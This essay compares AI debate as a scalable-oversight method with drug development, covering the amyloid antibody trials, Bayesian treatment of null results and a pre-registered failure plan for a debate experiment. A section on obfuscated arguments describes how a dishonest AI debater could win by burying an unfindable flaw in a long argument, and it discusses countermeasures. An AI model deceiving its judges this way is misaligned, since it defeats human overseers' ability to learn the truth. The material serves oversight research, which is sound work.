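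One possible reason is that genetic studies compare people whose levels have differed since birth, whereas these patients began treatment when already ill. According to BioSpace's *Details from Novartis’ failed cardiovascular trial offer ‘little silver lining’ for rivals* (2026), 35 per cent of patients also stopped taking pelacarsen early, although those who took it without interruption did no better than patients on placebo.

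Other drugs will test the target better than further analysis of this one. According to The Straits Times' *Trial failures of Novartis, Novo Nordisk heart drugs leave experts guessing*, Amgen and Eli Lilly are testing compounds that lower lipoprotein(a) by about 95 per cent, and their trials include more people who have never had a heart attack or stroke. The results should arrive in 2028 and 2029. If both drugs also fail, it will be hard to attribute pelacarsen's failure to the drug rather than the target.

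### The target of debate

In debate, the counterpart of a drug target is the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute before a judge of limited ability. Debate has no equivalent of people born with a gene switched off, but it does have mathematical results about when the assumption would hold.

Irving and colleagues gave the first of these in their 2018 proposal, using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They considered a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. She can settle questions that have a short proof, a class called NP, with the help of one adviser she doesn't trust, and any question in PSPACE with the help of two perfect debaters. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP and includes problems that take little memory but an enormous amount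 of time.

A board game shows how two debaters can help a judge so much. Suppose the claim is that White can force a win within 20 moves, and that each player has ten options at every turn. The judge can't inspect all 10^20 possible games. In a debate, one debater plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge watches a single game. If White can force a win, the debater playing White will win whatever Black does, so the judge only has to recognise that the final position is a win.

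The argument assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge makes no mistake about the last step. Perfect play is hard, since finding the best move may mean searching most of those 10^20 games. A real AI system may be fairly sure that White is winning and still not know what to play next.

A 2023 result, doubly-efficient debate, relaxes this requirement. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the honest debater needs only modest computation, and the dishonest debater gains no advantage from vastly greater resources. But the honest debater needs a procedure for reaching the answer in steps that the judge can check.

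### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way for a dishonest debater to win. The debater makes a long argument that contains a mistake neither side can find. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't show where the argument goes wrong. The judge can't reject every argument in which no one can find a mistake, because that would rule out sound arguments too.

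Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The debater splits the claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each being that the number has no factor in a particular range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so one of the smaller claims must be false, but nobody knows a practical way to find out which. An honest debater who challenges one at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one.

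In this example, the honest debater could show the judge the quick test instead. The problem is more serious when the debater can't explain the source of its knowledge, such as patterns absorbed from millions of examples. Barnes and Christiano's objection therefore depends on the empirical assumptions that important questions allow arguments like this and that dishonest debaters will learn to make them.

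Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a reply in 2025. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true, without finding the false one. The prover then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that its probability is too high or too low. The debaters repeat the process on that claim until they reach something the judge can check.

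In the example, the estimator could give each of the 1,000 smaller claims a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. The prover can't point to a large error in any of these estimates, yet together they imply that about one claim is false, which is enough to undermine the conclusion. The dishonest argument no longer works, and the honest debater needs only about as much computation as its opponent.

The drawback is that the protocol relies on an assumption called stability, which requires a true answer to have at least one supporting argument that still holds when the probabilities are slightly wrong. Some true answers may depend on a long series of steps that must all hold exactly, and the protocol could reject those along with the obfuscated lies.

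| Theoretical result | Main assumptions | Experimental sign that they don't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Perfect debaters and a judge who checks the last step correctly | Honest debaters know the answer but can't find the winning reply |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | A step-by-step procedure that the judge can check | Judges disagree about single steps, as in Ought's experiment |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | True answers have stable arguments | Small changes in the probabilities reverse verdicts on true answers |

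### Why a proof is weaker support than a gene

Genetic evidence comes from real people, so it includes the effects of biology that nobody has thought of. Researchers could discover that HDL doesn't protect the heart without understanding why. A proof, however, covers only what is in its definitions. If they include a judge who always checks the last step correctly, the proof can't show that a confident tone misleads real judges.

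Genetic evidence also gives a rough effect size, such as 30 per cent lower odds of heart disease. The debate proofs don't predict how much accuracy a given judge will gain, so a small gain in an experiment neither supports nor contradicts them. In that respect they resemble a computer simulation of a disease, which can show that a treatment is possible in principle, though the result depends on the modeller's equations.

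Proofs do have the advantage that their assumptions are explicit, so debate researchers can test them one by one. Pelacarsen's developers had no such list of conditions under which the genetic evidence would apply to patients in their sixties.

Experiments on whether truth is easier to argue for than falsehood are closer to genetic evidence, because they use real debaters and judges. In an early experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters revealed a few pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge who couldn't see the rest. Debate greatly improved the judge's accuracy, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel, which removed most of the difficulty. Khan and colleagues provide better evidence, since their debaters could misrepresent the story they were arguing about, and more persuasive debaters still led judges to the truth more often.

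William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise, a result Elasky and colleagues note. Debate's target is sound only if critics improve fast enough to keep finding the flaws in that work.

A debate experiment may succeed without supporting the target, just as a successful CETP inhibitor doesn't support the HDL idea. The complexity argument depends on replies and counter-replies, but almost all the gains that Elasky and colleagues found came from the critic's opening statement, so the gains support criticism more than debate.

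### Results that would count against the target

Oversight researchers have no agreed standard for deciding that a target is wrong. The table gives a proposed reading for each of five patterns of results, using the distinctions that mattered for CETP.

| Pattern | Most likely diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Debaters miss the flaw, but somewhat better debaters find it | The debaters were too weak |
| Judges reject a false answer after an honest critique, then return to it after the dishonest reply | The target is wrong for these judges |
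| As debaters improve, false arguments gain at least as much as true ones | The target is wrong at higher levels of skill |
| Finding a flaw takes ever more work than hiding it as questions get harder | The target is wrong for this kind of question |
| Debate helps, but a single critique or the quotations help just as much | The protocol is useful for a different reason |

The first and fourth patterns can look identical in a single experiment, because in both the honest debater never states the decisive flaw. This is a failure at the first step from argument to verdict, which normally suggests poor delivery. But if the flaw is too hard for any comparable debater to find, this is the failure that Barnes and Christiano predicted, and it counts against the idea.

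A team could separate the two by varying the difficulty and measuring the effort on each side. Suppose that hiding a flaw in a 10-step argument takes one minute of computing and finding it takes two, and that hiding one in a 40-step argument takes four minutes. If finding the flaw in the longer argument takes eight minutes, the honest debater only needs a fixed advantage in resources. If it takes 500, no realistic increase in the honest debater's resources will keep up as arguments get longer.

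One experiment with such a pattern would not be enough. The pattern should appear with debaters and judges from several model families, with debaters trained to win, in more than one format and on several sets of questions. Each experiment should show that judges read and checked the arguments and could use an expert's critique. Different teams should run at least some of the experiments, because a single team may repeat the same mistake in its instructions to the models.

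The null results so far fall well short of showing that the target was wrong, since the experiments had untrained debaters, critics with no advantage over the judge, or comparison groups that saw the same quotations. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the gap between critic and judge distinguished the two null pairings from the three successful ones, but the judge's general ability did not. Five pairings are too few to establish that this gap predicts success, but researchers can measure it before the next experiment. A null result with a critic much better than the judge would be far harder to reconcile with the idea behind debate.

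## How far one null result should lower confidence

A null result counts against an idea only if it would have been less likely had the idea been right. Suppose the idea is that debate raises the accuracy of a certain kind of judge by at least 5 points. How far a null result should lower confidence in that idea depends on three numbers:

- *q*, the chance that the delivery, dose and population were all adequate;
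- *d*, the experiment's power, or its chance of detecting the effect if they were;
- *a*, the chance of a positive result when there is no effect to detect, usually 5 per cent.

If the idea is wrong, the chance of a null is 1 − a. If it is right, the experiment may have been adequate and missed the effect by bad luck, or it may have been inadequate and had no effect to find:

*chance of a null if the idea is right = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)(1 − a)*

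Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. To apply it, a researcher multiplies the odds that the idea is right by the ratio of the second chance to the first, which simplifies to:

*ratio = 1 − q × (d − a) ÷ (1 − a)*

A ratio of 1 leaves belief unchanged, and a ratio near 0 reduces it almost to zero. The table shows the calculation for two invented experiments, both starting from a 50 per cent belief in the idea.

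| | Weak experiment | Strong experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery adequate | 50% | Practically certain |
| Dose adequate | 50% | 95% |
| Population adequate | 80% | 90% |
| All three adequate (*q*) | 0.2 | 0.855 |
| Power (*d*) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of a null if the idea is right | 86% | 22% |
| Chance of a null if the idea is wrong | 95% | 95% |
| Belief in the idea after a null | 47.5% | 19% |

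The weak experiment's null is almost uninformative.

A null should also lower confidence in the experiment. In the strong case, the chance that the set-up was adequate falls from 85.5 to about 77 per cent, so most of the blame belongs to the idea. Philosophers call the problem of dividing blame between a theory and the assumptions behind its test the Quine–Duhem problem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem can't be solved. A similar objection applies to the formula, since it divides the blame only after someone has supplied *q*.

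The two studies by Recchia and colleagues show how much power matters. The first had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a 5-point gain from arguments for both sides. The second would almost certainly have detected a 5-point gain from its list of research questions. If *q* was between 0.3 and 0.6 in each, the first null lowers a 50 per cent belief in the two-sided arguments to between 45 and 48 per cent. The second lowers a 50 per cent belief in the list to between 29 and 41 per cent.

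### Which check to buy first

The chances of adequate delivery, dose and population multiply together, so raising one does little while the others stay low. The next table shows how far a null result from the weak experiment should have lowered confidence if various faults had been fixed.

| Repair | Belief after a null |
|---|---|
| None | 47.5% |
| Population certainly adequate | 46.9% |
| Power raised to 90% | 45.1% |
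| Delivery certainly adequate | 44.8% |
| Dose certainly adequate | 44.8% |
| Delivery and dose both adequate | 38.3% |
| Delivery and dose adequate, power 90% | 22.1% |

Raising power from 50 to 90 per cent takes nearly three times as many judgements, and on its own it strengthens the evidence from a null result slightly less than confirming delivery of the intervention does. Delivery is usually the best thing to check first, because a team that has kept its transcripts and activity logs can measure it after the experiment. Testing the dose or the population normally requires new debates.

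Suppose an experiment matches the strong one, except that the team doesn't know whether the judges checked the decisive argument and puts the chance that they did at 50 per cent. Then *q* is about 0.43, and a null result lowers belief to 38 per cent. If the team finds from the logs that the judges did check the argument, *q* rises to 0.855 and belief falls to 19 per cent. If it finds that they never opened it, *q* is zero and belief returns to 50 per cent, although the accuracy figures haven't changed.

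A real check will be less reliable. If it comes out positive 90 per cent of the time when delivery was adequate and 30 per cent of the time when it wasn't, a positive check lowers belief to 30 per cent instead of 19. Iniparib's blood-cell test was one of these less reliable checks. The check also has to concern an early step, because if a judge reads and checks a sound argument and still isn't persuaded, that may be evidence that the idea is wrong.

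Drug developers reason similarly. According to EFSPI's *MODEL-BASED DRUG DEVELOPMENT* (2011), a set of slides for a meeting of pharmaceutical statisticians, developers must reach an effective level of the drug to be confident that they have "tested the mechanism and can walk away from a negative result". But developers hardly agree on how to define that level, according to the slides. For one drug, different estimates of how tightly it bound its target led to predicted effective doses of 5 mg, which left a twofold safety margin, and 20 mg, which left none.

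### Three nulls with the same fault

A second null result adds less evidence if it could share a hidden cause with the first, as with repeated drug failures. The table shows repeats of the strong experiment. In the middle column, each repeat has an independent chance of a fault, while in the last column, either all the repeats have the fault or none does.

| Number of nulls | Independent faults | One shared fault |
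|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 5% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| 10 | Practically 0 | 12.7% |

If every repeat would share any fault in the set-up, belief never falls below 12.7 per cent, however many times the team runs the experiment. Each repeat makes bad luck a less likely explanation, but it cannot rule out the 14.5 per cent chance that the set-up was inadequate from the start.

Repeats by one team, with the same interface and pool of judges, are close to the last column. If the interface puts the quotations where few people scroll, every repeat will have that problem. If the pool consists of people who already know the subject, so will any new sample from it. Most real repeats fall between the columns. If the strong experiment's population problem carried over to every repeat but its dose problem occurred independently in each, three nulls would lower belief to about 9 per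 cent.

The two reading-comprehension experiments by Parrish and colleagues shared some possible causes of a null result but not others. The second used better judges and longer debates, but the judges could read the story in both, and the comparison group had the same quotations. If debate helps mainly when the judge can't see the source, the second null result adds little to the evidence from the first.

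Separate teams can also share a fault. Zhu cites a review of 87 trials of add-on drugs for cognitive problems in schizophrenia. Only 10 of the trials required patients to show a cognitive deficit on an objective test, so most of the trials probably included people with little to gain. Zhu noted in 2021 that no effective drug for these problems had been approved. Many of the disappointing trials may have failed for this one reason, so dozens of them together may be weaker evidence that the condition is untreatable than they appear.

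Varied evidence is not always better. *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models the testing of a hypothesis with instruments that might not work. In some cases in the model, two favourable results from the same instrument support the hypothesis more than two from independent instruments. An unreliable instrument in the model gives random answers, so agreement between an instrument's readings is a sign that it works.

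*The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) showed that varied evidence regains its advantage if unreliable instruments are biased in one direction. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* uses a less extreme model, with random error in good instruments and imperfect bias in bad ones, and finds that exceptions remain but are much rarer. A faulty oversight experiment returns a null about 95 per cent of the time, so it is more like a biased instrument than a random one. Repeated nulls from one set-up are therefore not evidence that the set-up works.

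### Error rates in drug development

Published models of drug development use similar arithmetic, mostly to explain why promising laboratory results do not lead to working drugs. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* (Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues, 2019) models every pairing of 20,000 genes with 10,000 diseases and assumes that 100 genes contribute to each disease, so one pairing in 200 is real.

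Suppose researchers test 100,000 of these pairings at random, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate. They will detect 400 of the 500 real pairings but also report 4,975 false ones, so about 92.6 per cent of their discoveries will be wrong. That share falls to 54 per cent assuming 1,000 genes per disease and rises to 99 per cent assuming 10.

Hingorani and colleagues also worked backwards from the success rate of drugs in human trials, which they put at 10 per cent. They concluded that only about 6.7 per cent of the targets entering those trials were right. To get there they assumed that a wrong target is the only reason drugs fail in trials, although they put its actual share at about two in three late-stage failures. That amounts to setting *q* to 1. Without the assumption, the estimate becomes:

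*share of right targets = (success rate − a) ÷ (q × (d − a))*

In Pfizer's review of its own programmes, at most 57 per cent had clearly tested their mechanism. Setting *q* to 0.57 raises the estimated share of right targets from 6.7 to 11.7 per cent. The laboratory evidence still looks poor, but nearly half of the right targets would have gone into trials that couldn't show they were right.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) were more interested in the quality of the tests. They defined a test's predictive validity as the correlation between its results and the outcome that eventually matters, such as drug approval. In one of their examples, a tenth of the candidates are good, and each test has a pass mark that only the top tenth of the original candidates would reach. The tests correlate with one another as strongly as with the outcome. The last column of the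 table follows from their figures.

| Tests in a row | Correlation | Candidates screened per good one found | Good candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 14 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 33 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 70 | 86% |

Three mediocre tests reject far more good candidates than one excellent test. Adding a test can also lower the quality of the candidates that pass, if it agrees closely with an earlier test but poorly with the final outcome. The shared-fault problem therefore affects positive results as well as nulls. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they studied, raising a test's correlation with the final outcome by 0.1 improved decisions more than testing ten times as many candidates.

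Oversight researchers can cheaply test ten times as much by using AI judges. If those judges' verdicts poorly predict how human supervisors would do, thousands of extra debates will be less useful than a modest experiment with people doing realistic work. We don't know how much less useful, because estimating the correlation between experimental results and real supervision would require trying many protocols in both settings.

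The one-in-200 starting point does not carry over to oversight experiments, because it describes a random pick from a huge grid, whereas researchers have proposed only a few oversight protocols, each with an argument behind it. Hingorani and colleagues also recommend testing every gene at once in human genetic studies, with a false-positive threshold of 5 in 100 million. This remedy has no obvious counterpart in oversight research.

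### When the inputs are guesses

One objection to this calculation is that nobody knows *q*, so a figure such as 0.855 makes a guess look like a measurement. The starting belief is no more certain. Even for drugs, where there are thousands of past trials to count, *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* reports a phase II success rate nearly twice as high as earlier analyses did. Scannell and Bosley accept that estimates of predictive validity will be educated guesses at best.

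Before a trial, drug developers write down their guess at how likely the drug is to work. The slides from EFSPI describe a planned trial of a painkiller for knee arthritis. The planners gave an 80 per cent weight to the drug having almost no effect and 20 per cent to a benefit averaging 1.45 points, close to the 1.6 points they expected from the established drug naproxen. A null from a fair trial with 80 per cent power would lower belief in a real benefit from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. If there were only an even chance that the dose was adequate, belief would fall only to 13 per cent.

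The table uses ranges to avoid false precision. For a weak experiment, *q* runs from 0.1 to 0.4 and power from 40 to 80 per cent. For a strong one, *q* runs from 0.7 to 0.95 and power from 80 to 95 per cent.

| Belief before | After a weak null | After a strong null |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15–19% | 2–10% |
| 50% | 41–49% | 9–31% |
| 80% | 73–79% | 29–64% |

The ranges for weak and strong nulls don't overlap in any row, so the difference between them doesn't depend on the exact inputs. A sceptic and an enthusiast will still disagree after one strong null, but usually by less than before.

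Sometimes the range falls on both sides of a decision threshold. A funder who began at 80 per cent and would drop debate below 50 can't tell from the last row what to do after a strong null. With *q* at the middle of its range, the uncertainty about power puts the funder's confidence between 47 and 58 per cent. With power at the middle of its range, the uncertainty about *q* puts it between 41 and 61. This funder would learn more by paying someone to find out whether the judges had checked the arguments than to estimate the experiment's power more exactly.

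## When explanations for failure become excuses

After a null result, anyone can defend a favoured idea by arguing that *q*, the chance that the delivery, dose and population were all adequate, was low. Often they will be right. But every experiment has some flaw, so a determined defender can always blame one and never become less confident in the idea.

Companies developing amyloid-beta antibodies for Alzheimer's disease explained their failures this way for more than a decade. They eventually produced two drugs that modestly slow the disease. Some of their explanations led to new trials, while others went untested.

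### Solanezumab

Eli Lilly's antibody solanezumab binds to free-floating amyloid-beta but not to existing plaques. Two phase III trials, EXPEDITION 1 (1,012 people) and EXPEDITION 2 (1,040 people), tested it in mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease. Participants received either 400 mg every four weeks or a placebo for 18 months.

The first trial found no significant benefit for thinking or daily activities, but patients with mild disease seemed to do better on cognitive tests. According to BioCentury's *Solanezumab*, Lilly then changed the analysis plan for EXPEDITION 2 before it locked the data. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* reports that the new main outcome was cognition in patients with mild disease. This was a fair test of whether the drug helped those patients, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. Patients on the drug did 1.7 points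 better on a 90-point scale, with a plausible range from 3.5 points better to 0.1 worse.

Lilly also pooled the patients with mild disease from both trials and found that solanezumab had slowed their cognitive decline by about 34 per cent. That figure was probably too high, because it included the EXPEDITION 1 data that had suggested the subgroup.

Another, newer explanation was that about a quarter of the patients with mild disease who had been tested for amyloid had no sign of it, so an anti-amyloid drug could hardly have helped them. EXPEDITION3 therefore enrolled 2,129 people with mild disease and confirmed amyloid. *Trial of Solanezumab for Mild Dementia Due to Alzheimer's Disease* (2018) reports that patients on the drug did 0.8 points better than those on placebo, with a confidence interval from 1.73 better to 0.14 worse. That is 11 per cent less decline than on placebo, and even the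 favourable end of the interval is only 23 per cent. If patients without amyloid had been diluting the effect, excluding them should have made it larger, but it was smaller than before.

The researchers offered four possible reasons for the failure. The drug had cut free amyloid-beta in the blood by more than 90 per cent, but that might not have affected the brain enough. The dose might have been too low, since the drug's concentration in spinal fluid was only 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of that in blood. The disease might have been too advanced, or amyloid might not cause it. Only the last would count against the amyloid hypothesis.

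In *Trial of Solanezumab in Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease*, Sperling, Donohue and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier start and a higher dose together. Their A4 trial enrolled 1,169 people aged 65 to 85 who had raised amyloid but no cognitive impairment. In 2017, after EXPEDITION3 failed, they raised the dose from 400 to 1,600 mg and extended the trial to 240 weeks. About 970 people had enrolled by then.

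Cognitive scores fell by 1.43 points on solanezumab and 1.13 on placebo. The drug's effect was plausibly between 0.82 points worse and 0.22 points better than placebo, which practically rules out the benefit of at least 0.53 points that the trial was designed to detect. Amyloid rose by 11.6 units on the drug and 19.3 on placebo, so the drug probably engaged its target.

Sperling and colleagues then suggested that the higher dose in A4 might have done harm by removing too much free amyloid-beta, although the explanation after EXPEDITION3 was that the dose may have been too low. Both could be true, but anyone who accepts both can explain away failure at any dose unless they name a dose that should work and test it. Lilly ended development instead of running such a test.

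Other programmes followed a similar path. *Immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease* reports that solanezumab also engaged its target in people with an inherited form of the disease, but that they did slightly worse on it. According to *Are we ready to use anti-amyloid therapy in Alzheimer's disease?*, the antibody crenezumab failed in two phase II trials in mild to moderate disease. Its developers then tested it in patients at an earlier stage, but stopped both phase III trials in 2019 because the trials were unlikely to succeed.

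### Aducanumab

Biogen's antibody aducanumab binds to plaques and removes them. The company tested it in early Alzheimer's disease in two phase III trials with the same design, EMERGE (1,638 people) and ENGAGE (1,647). Each compared a low dose, a high dose and a placebo over 78 weeks. Biogen stopped both trials in March 2019, after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Seven months later, with more data, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded.

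The main outcome was an 18-point scale of dementia severity. The table shows how much less patients worsened on the drug than on placebo.

| | EMERGE | ENGAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Low dose | 0.26 points | 0.18 points |
| High dose | 0.39 points (22%) | −0.03 points |

Only the high dose in EMERGE had a statistically significant effect. Biogen blamed ENGAGE's failure on its dosing. Partway through the trials, the company had raised the high dose for people with a gene variant that increases the risk of side effects. ENGAGE had recruited faster, so fewer of its patients received the full course at the raised dose. Among people who joined after the change, the two trials had similar results.

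Biogen's explanation is plausible, but the company proposed it after seeing the data. It also fits poorly with ENGAGE, where patients on the low dose did better than those on the high dose. EMERGE's positive result may have been due to chance.

Ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers rejected EMERGE as primary evidence that aducanumab worked, and the other was uncertain. The agency still granted accelerated approval in 2021 because the drug removed plaque, but it required another trial. Biogen started that trial but abandoned it and the drug in 2024, so nobody has properly tested the dosing explanation.

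### Lecanemab and donanemab

Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, also failed at first. Its phase II trial had to show at least an 80 per cent probability that the drug slowed decline by a quarter after 12 months, but the result was 64 per cent. In a planned secondary analysis at 18 months, however, patients on the highest dose had declined about 30 per cent less than those on placebo.

They then tested the highest dose for 18 months in a phase III trial of 1,795 people. On the same 18-point scale Biogen had used, patients worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points (range 0.23 to 0.67), or 27 per cent. Lilly's donanemab, which also removes plaque, had a similar effect in a 76-week trial of 1,736 people. Patients worsened by 1.72 points on donanemab and 2.42 on placebo.

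These results can be read as evidence that persisting was right. Sperling and colleagues point out that antibodies slowed decline when they brought plaque down towards normal levels, while smaller reductions had disappointing results. Luck is not a good explanation either. If ten trials of useless drugs each had a 2.5 per cent chance of a false success, at least one would succeed 22 per cent of the time, but a useless drug would produce a result as far from zero as lecanemab's only about once in 30,000 trials.

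Critics say the long effort to save the amyloid hypothesis has produced only a small benefit. A common estimate of the smallest change a doctor would notice in a patient with mild impairment is about 1 point, roughly twice lecanemab's average effect. Defenders reply that a threshold for change in one patient shouldn't be used to judge a difference between group averages. Lecanemab and donanemab can also cause brain swelling, which scans found in 12.6 per cent of patients on lecanemab and 24 per cent of those on donanemab, compared with about 2 per cent on placebo.

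Solanezumab's results also complicate the plaque explanation. In EXPEDITION3, patients on the drug worsened by 0.34 points less on the 18-point scale than those on placebo, with a range from 0.11 to 0.57. The difference was only 15 per cent of the decline on placebo, and it was a secondary outcome, so the researchers rightly did not claim success. Still, the gap between the failed drug and the successful one was smaller than their main results suggest.

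| Explanation for failure | New trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Solanezumab helps only in mild disease | EXPEDITION 2 (revised outcome) and EXPEDITION3 | Missed twice |
| Too many patients had no amyloid | EXPEDITION3 | Missed |
| Solanezumab was given too late, or at too low a dose | A4, which changed both | Missed |
| The higher dose of solanezumab did harm | None | Untested |
| Too few ENGAGE patients had the full dose of aducanumab | Started, then abandoned | Untested |
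| Lecanemab needs the highest dose and 18 months | Phase III | Confirmed |

Researchers were justified in continuing to target amyloid, but their persistence with solanezumab is harder to defend, because the four large trials enrolled 5,350 people and each new explanation for failure was itself tested and failed. Lecanemab's success doesn't support those explanations, because lecanemab acts on a different form of amyloid.

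### Why failing projects are hard to end

Managers may continue a weak project because they have no other project to move to, as well as because they are reluctant to waste what they have already spent, as Mann and colleagues described. In 2004 Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein compared cancer drugs from established companies with those from small companies that had never brought a drug to market. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from phase I to phase II, but their phase II results were worse. The pattern was stronger among small companies with plenty of cash, which suggests that they continued because they could afford to and had nothing else to develop.

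Personal responsibility matters too. In a 1976 experiment by the psychologist Barry Staw, business students divided research money between two divisions of an imaginary company. Students who had chosen a division themselves and then learned it was doing badly gave it about $13 million of the next $20 million. Students who learned that someone else had made the bad choice gave the division about $9 million. The students had no careers at stake, so the experiment is weaker evidence about real companies than the cancer drug data.

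AstraZeneca tried to change these incentives. Its earlier targets rewarded teams for the number of drugs they moved forward, which gave them a reason to advance weak ones. Under the "five rights", the company encouraged "truth seeking", in which teams look for evidence that could end a project as well as evidence that could save it. The company credits this culture with part of its higher success rate, although other changes could also explain the rise.

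Abandoning a failed drug can also mean losing a useful treatment. Petsko (2010) argued in *When failure should be the option* that companies bury drugs that fail in phase II, even though these drugs have already passed basic safety tests and might treat other diseases. For example, a failed cancer drug might help in Alzheimer's disease, because both diseases involve the pathways that control whether cells survive. Trying a drug on a new disease doesn't excuse the original failure, because the new use is a separate claim that can fail on its own.

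### Four safeguards

Developers can make excuses harder by setting go and no-go criteria, which are rules written before a trial for deciding whether to continue or stop based on the results. A common version uses two numbers: the benefit the developer hopes for and the smallest benefit worth having. The developer continues if the results make a benefit below the smaller number unlikely, and stops if they practically rule out the larger one. If A4's planned benefit of 0.53 points had been the larger number, the developer would have had to stop under this rule.

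People outside the project should decide what went wrong. *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice* (Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) showed that outsiders can do some of this work with public records. The team scored 125 trials on four yes-or-no criteria covering the importance of the question, the design, recruitment and reporting. Only 33 trials (26.4 per cent) met all four. The team left out the quality of the analysis because they could not score it objectively as a yes or no. They also acknowledged that one large heart trial failed the design criterion but still changed medical practice. Outsiders can therefore find flaws quite reliably, but a flaw may not be the reason for a null result.

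Every explanation should also lead to a prediction that a new trial can test. Li and colleagues describe a bladder cancer trial in which atezolizumab did not significantly delay recurrence overall. In an exploratory analysis, the drug cut the rate of recurrence or death by 42 per cent in patients with tumour DNA in their blood. A later trial, IMvigor011, enrolled only such patients and confirmed a benefit.

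Reanalysing the old data is a poor substitute for collecting new data. Li and colleagues describe a kidney cancer trial in which 51 per cent of the placebo group later switched to the drug, pazopanib. The death rate was 9 per cent lower in the group that started on pazopanib, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. After a statistical adjustment for the switching, the estimated reduction was 50 per cent. Li and colleagues say this confirmed the drug's efficacy, but they also say such adjustments should only be used to generate hypotheses unless researchers plan them in advance. The second position is safer, because the adjusted figure depends on assumptions about why patients switched.

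Finally, developers should limit the number of rescues. Suppose each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being a fair test, 90 per cent power if it is fair, and a 5 per cent chance of a false success.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of missing a sound idea | Chance that a wrong idea succeeds at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 5 | 4% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 40% |

Stopping after one attempt would repeat the mistake that clinicians nearly made with PARP inhibitors after iniparib failed. Allowing ten attempts would let through two in five of the wrong ideas. Allowing two more attempts after the first failure is a reasonable compromise here, although a sound idea would be easier to miss if the same fault carried over between attempts.

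### Cheap retests and new models

Oversight researchers need these rules more than drug companies do. Solanezumab's four trials took more than a decade, and the cost of each gave Lilly a strong reason to think before starting another. A team with AI judges can change the prompt and rerun a debate experiment in a day. It could make ten attempts in two weeks and publish only the one that worked, without meaning to mislead anyone.

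New models may also justify a retest, because a debate between better models is a different intervention. But "the models have improved" will be true after every null result, so it isn't a sufficient reason on its own.

Before retesting with a new model, a team should have to name the weakness that caused the failure and show that the new model has less of it. In the two null pairings that Elasky and colleagues reported, for instance, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. A retest would be justified if a new critic were clearly better than the judge at this, but not if both models had improved equally. A stronger judge would also have less to gain from debate.

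### A failure plan for one debate experiment

For example, a team might plan to test the claim that AI debaters' arguments raise human judges' accuracy by at least 5 points on questions about a story the judges can't see, compared with showing them only the quotations from those arguments.

The team recruits 130 judges, who each answer 30 questions: ten with quotations only, ten with quotations and a debate, and ten with quotations and a critique. An expert writes some of the critiques, and the rest are harmless filler. In a pilot, this mixture raised accuracy by about 5 points. The main experiment goes ahead only if judges in the pilot score between 60 and 80 per cent with quotations alone, so that they have room to improve.

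Each condition gets 1,300 judgements. If judges score about 75 per cent without the debate and their judgements are close to independent, the plausible range will extend about 3.3 points either side of the estimated gain. The team will then have roughly an 85 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points, and about the same chance of ruling out a gain of 5 points if the true gain is zero.

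The first delivery check requires the honest debater to make the decisive point in at least 80 per cent of debates, according to two outside coders who don't know the verdicts. The second requires judges to open the quotation that supports that point in at least 60 per cent of the debates where the debater makes it. After the experiment, the team follows the first row that fits.

| Result | Decision |
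|---|---|
| The whole range for debate is below zero | Stop, and find out which false arguments misled the judges |
| The whole range for debate is above zero | Ask another team to repeat the experiment with new questions |
| Neither debate nor the critiques produce a detectable gain | Draw no conclusion about debate; repair the experiment and rerun it once |
| The range for debate includes both 0 and 5 | Double the number of judgements once; if the result is still unclear, stop |
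| The range stops short of 5, but a delivery check failed | Attempt a rescue aimed at that check |
| The range stops short of 5, and both delivery checks passed | Stop work on this claim and publish the result |

Doubling the sample after an unclear result means testing for an effect twice, which can raise the risk of a false success from 5 to about 8 per cent. The repeat by another team guards against this.

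The plan allows two rescues. Before each one, the team writes down which check failed, what it will change and what gain it expects. It then runs the experiment with new judges and new questions. A successful rescue counts only if it succeeds again in a second experiment, so a wrong idea would have about a 0.25 per cent chance (0.05²) of passing both experiments in each rescue. Switching to a new model uses up a rescue. The plan can also state when the team may reopen the claim, such as when new debaters make the decisive point in 95 per cent of debates. Someone whose funding doesn't depend on debate should apply the rules.

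Other teams may prefer different thresholds. A developer that would value a 2-point gain should use that as its target, but the experiment would then need about six times as many judgements.

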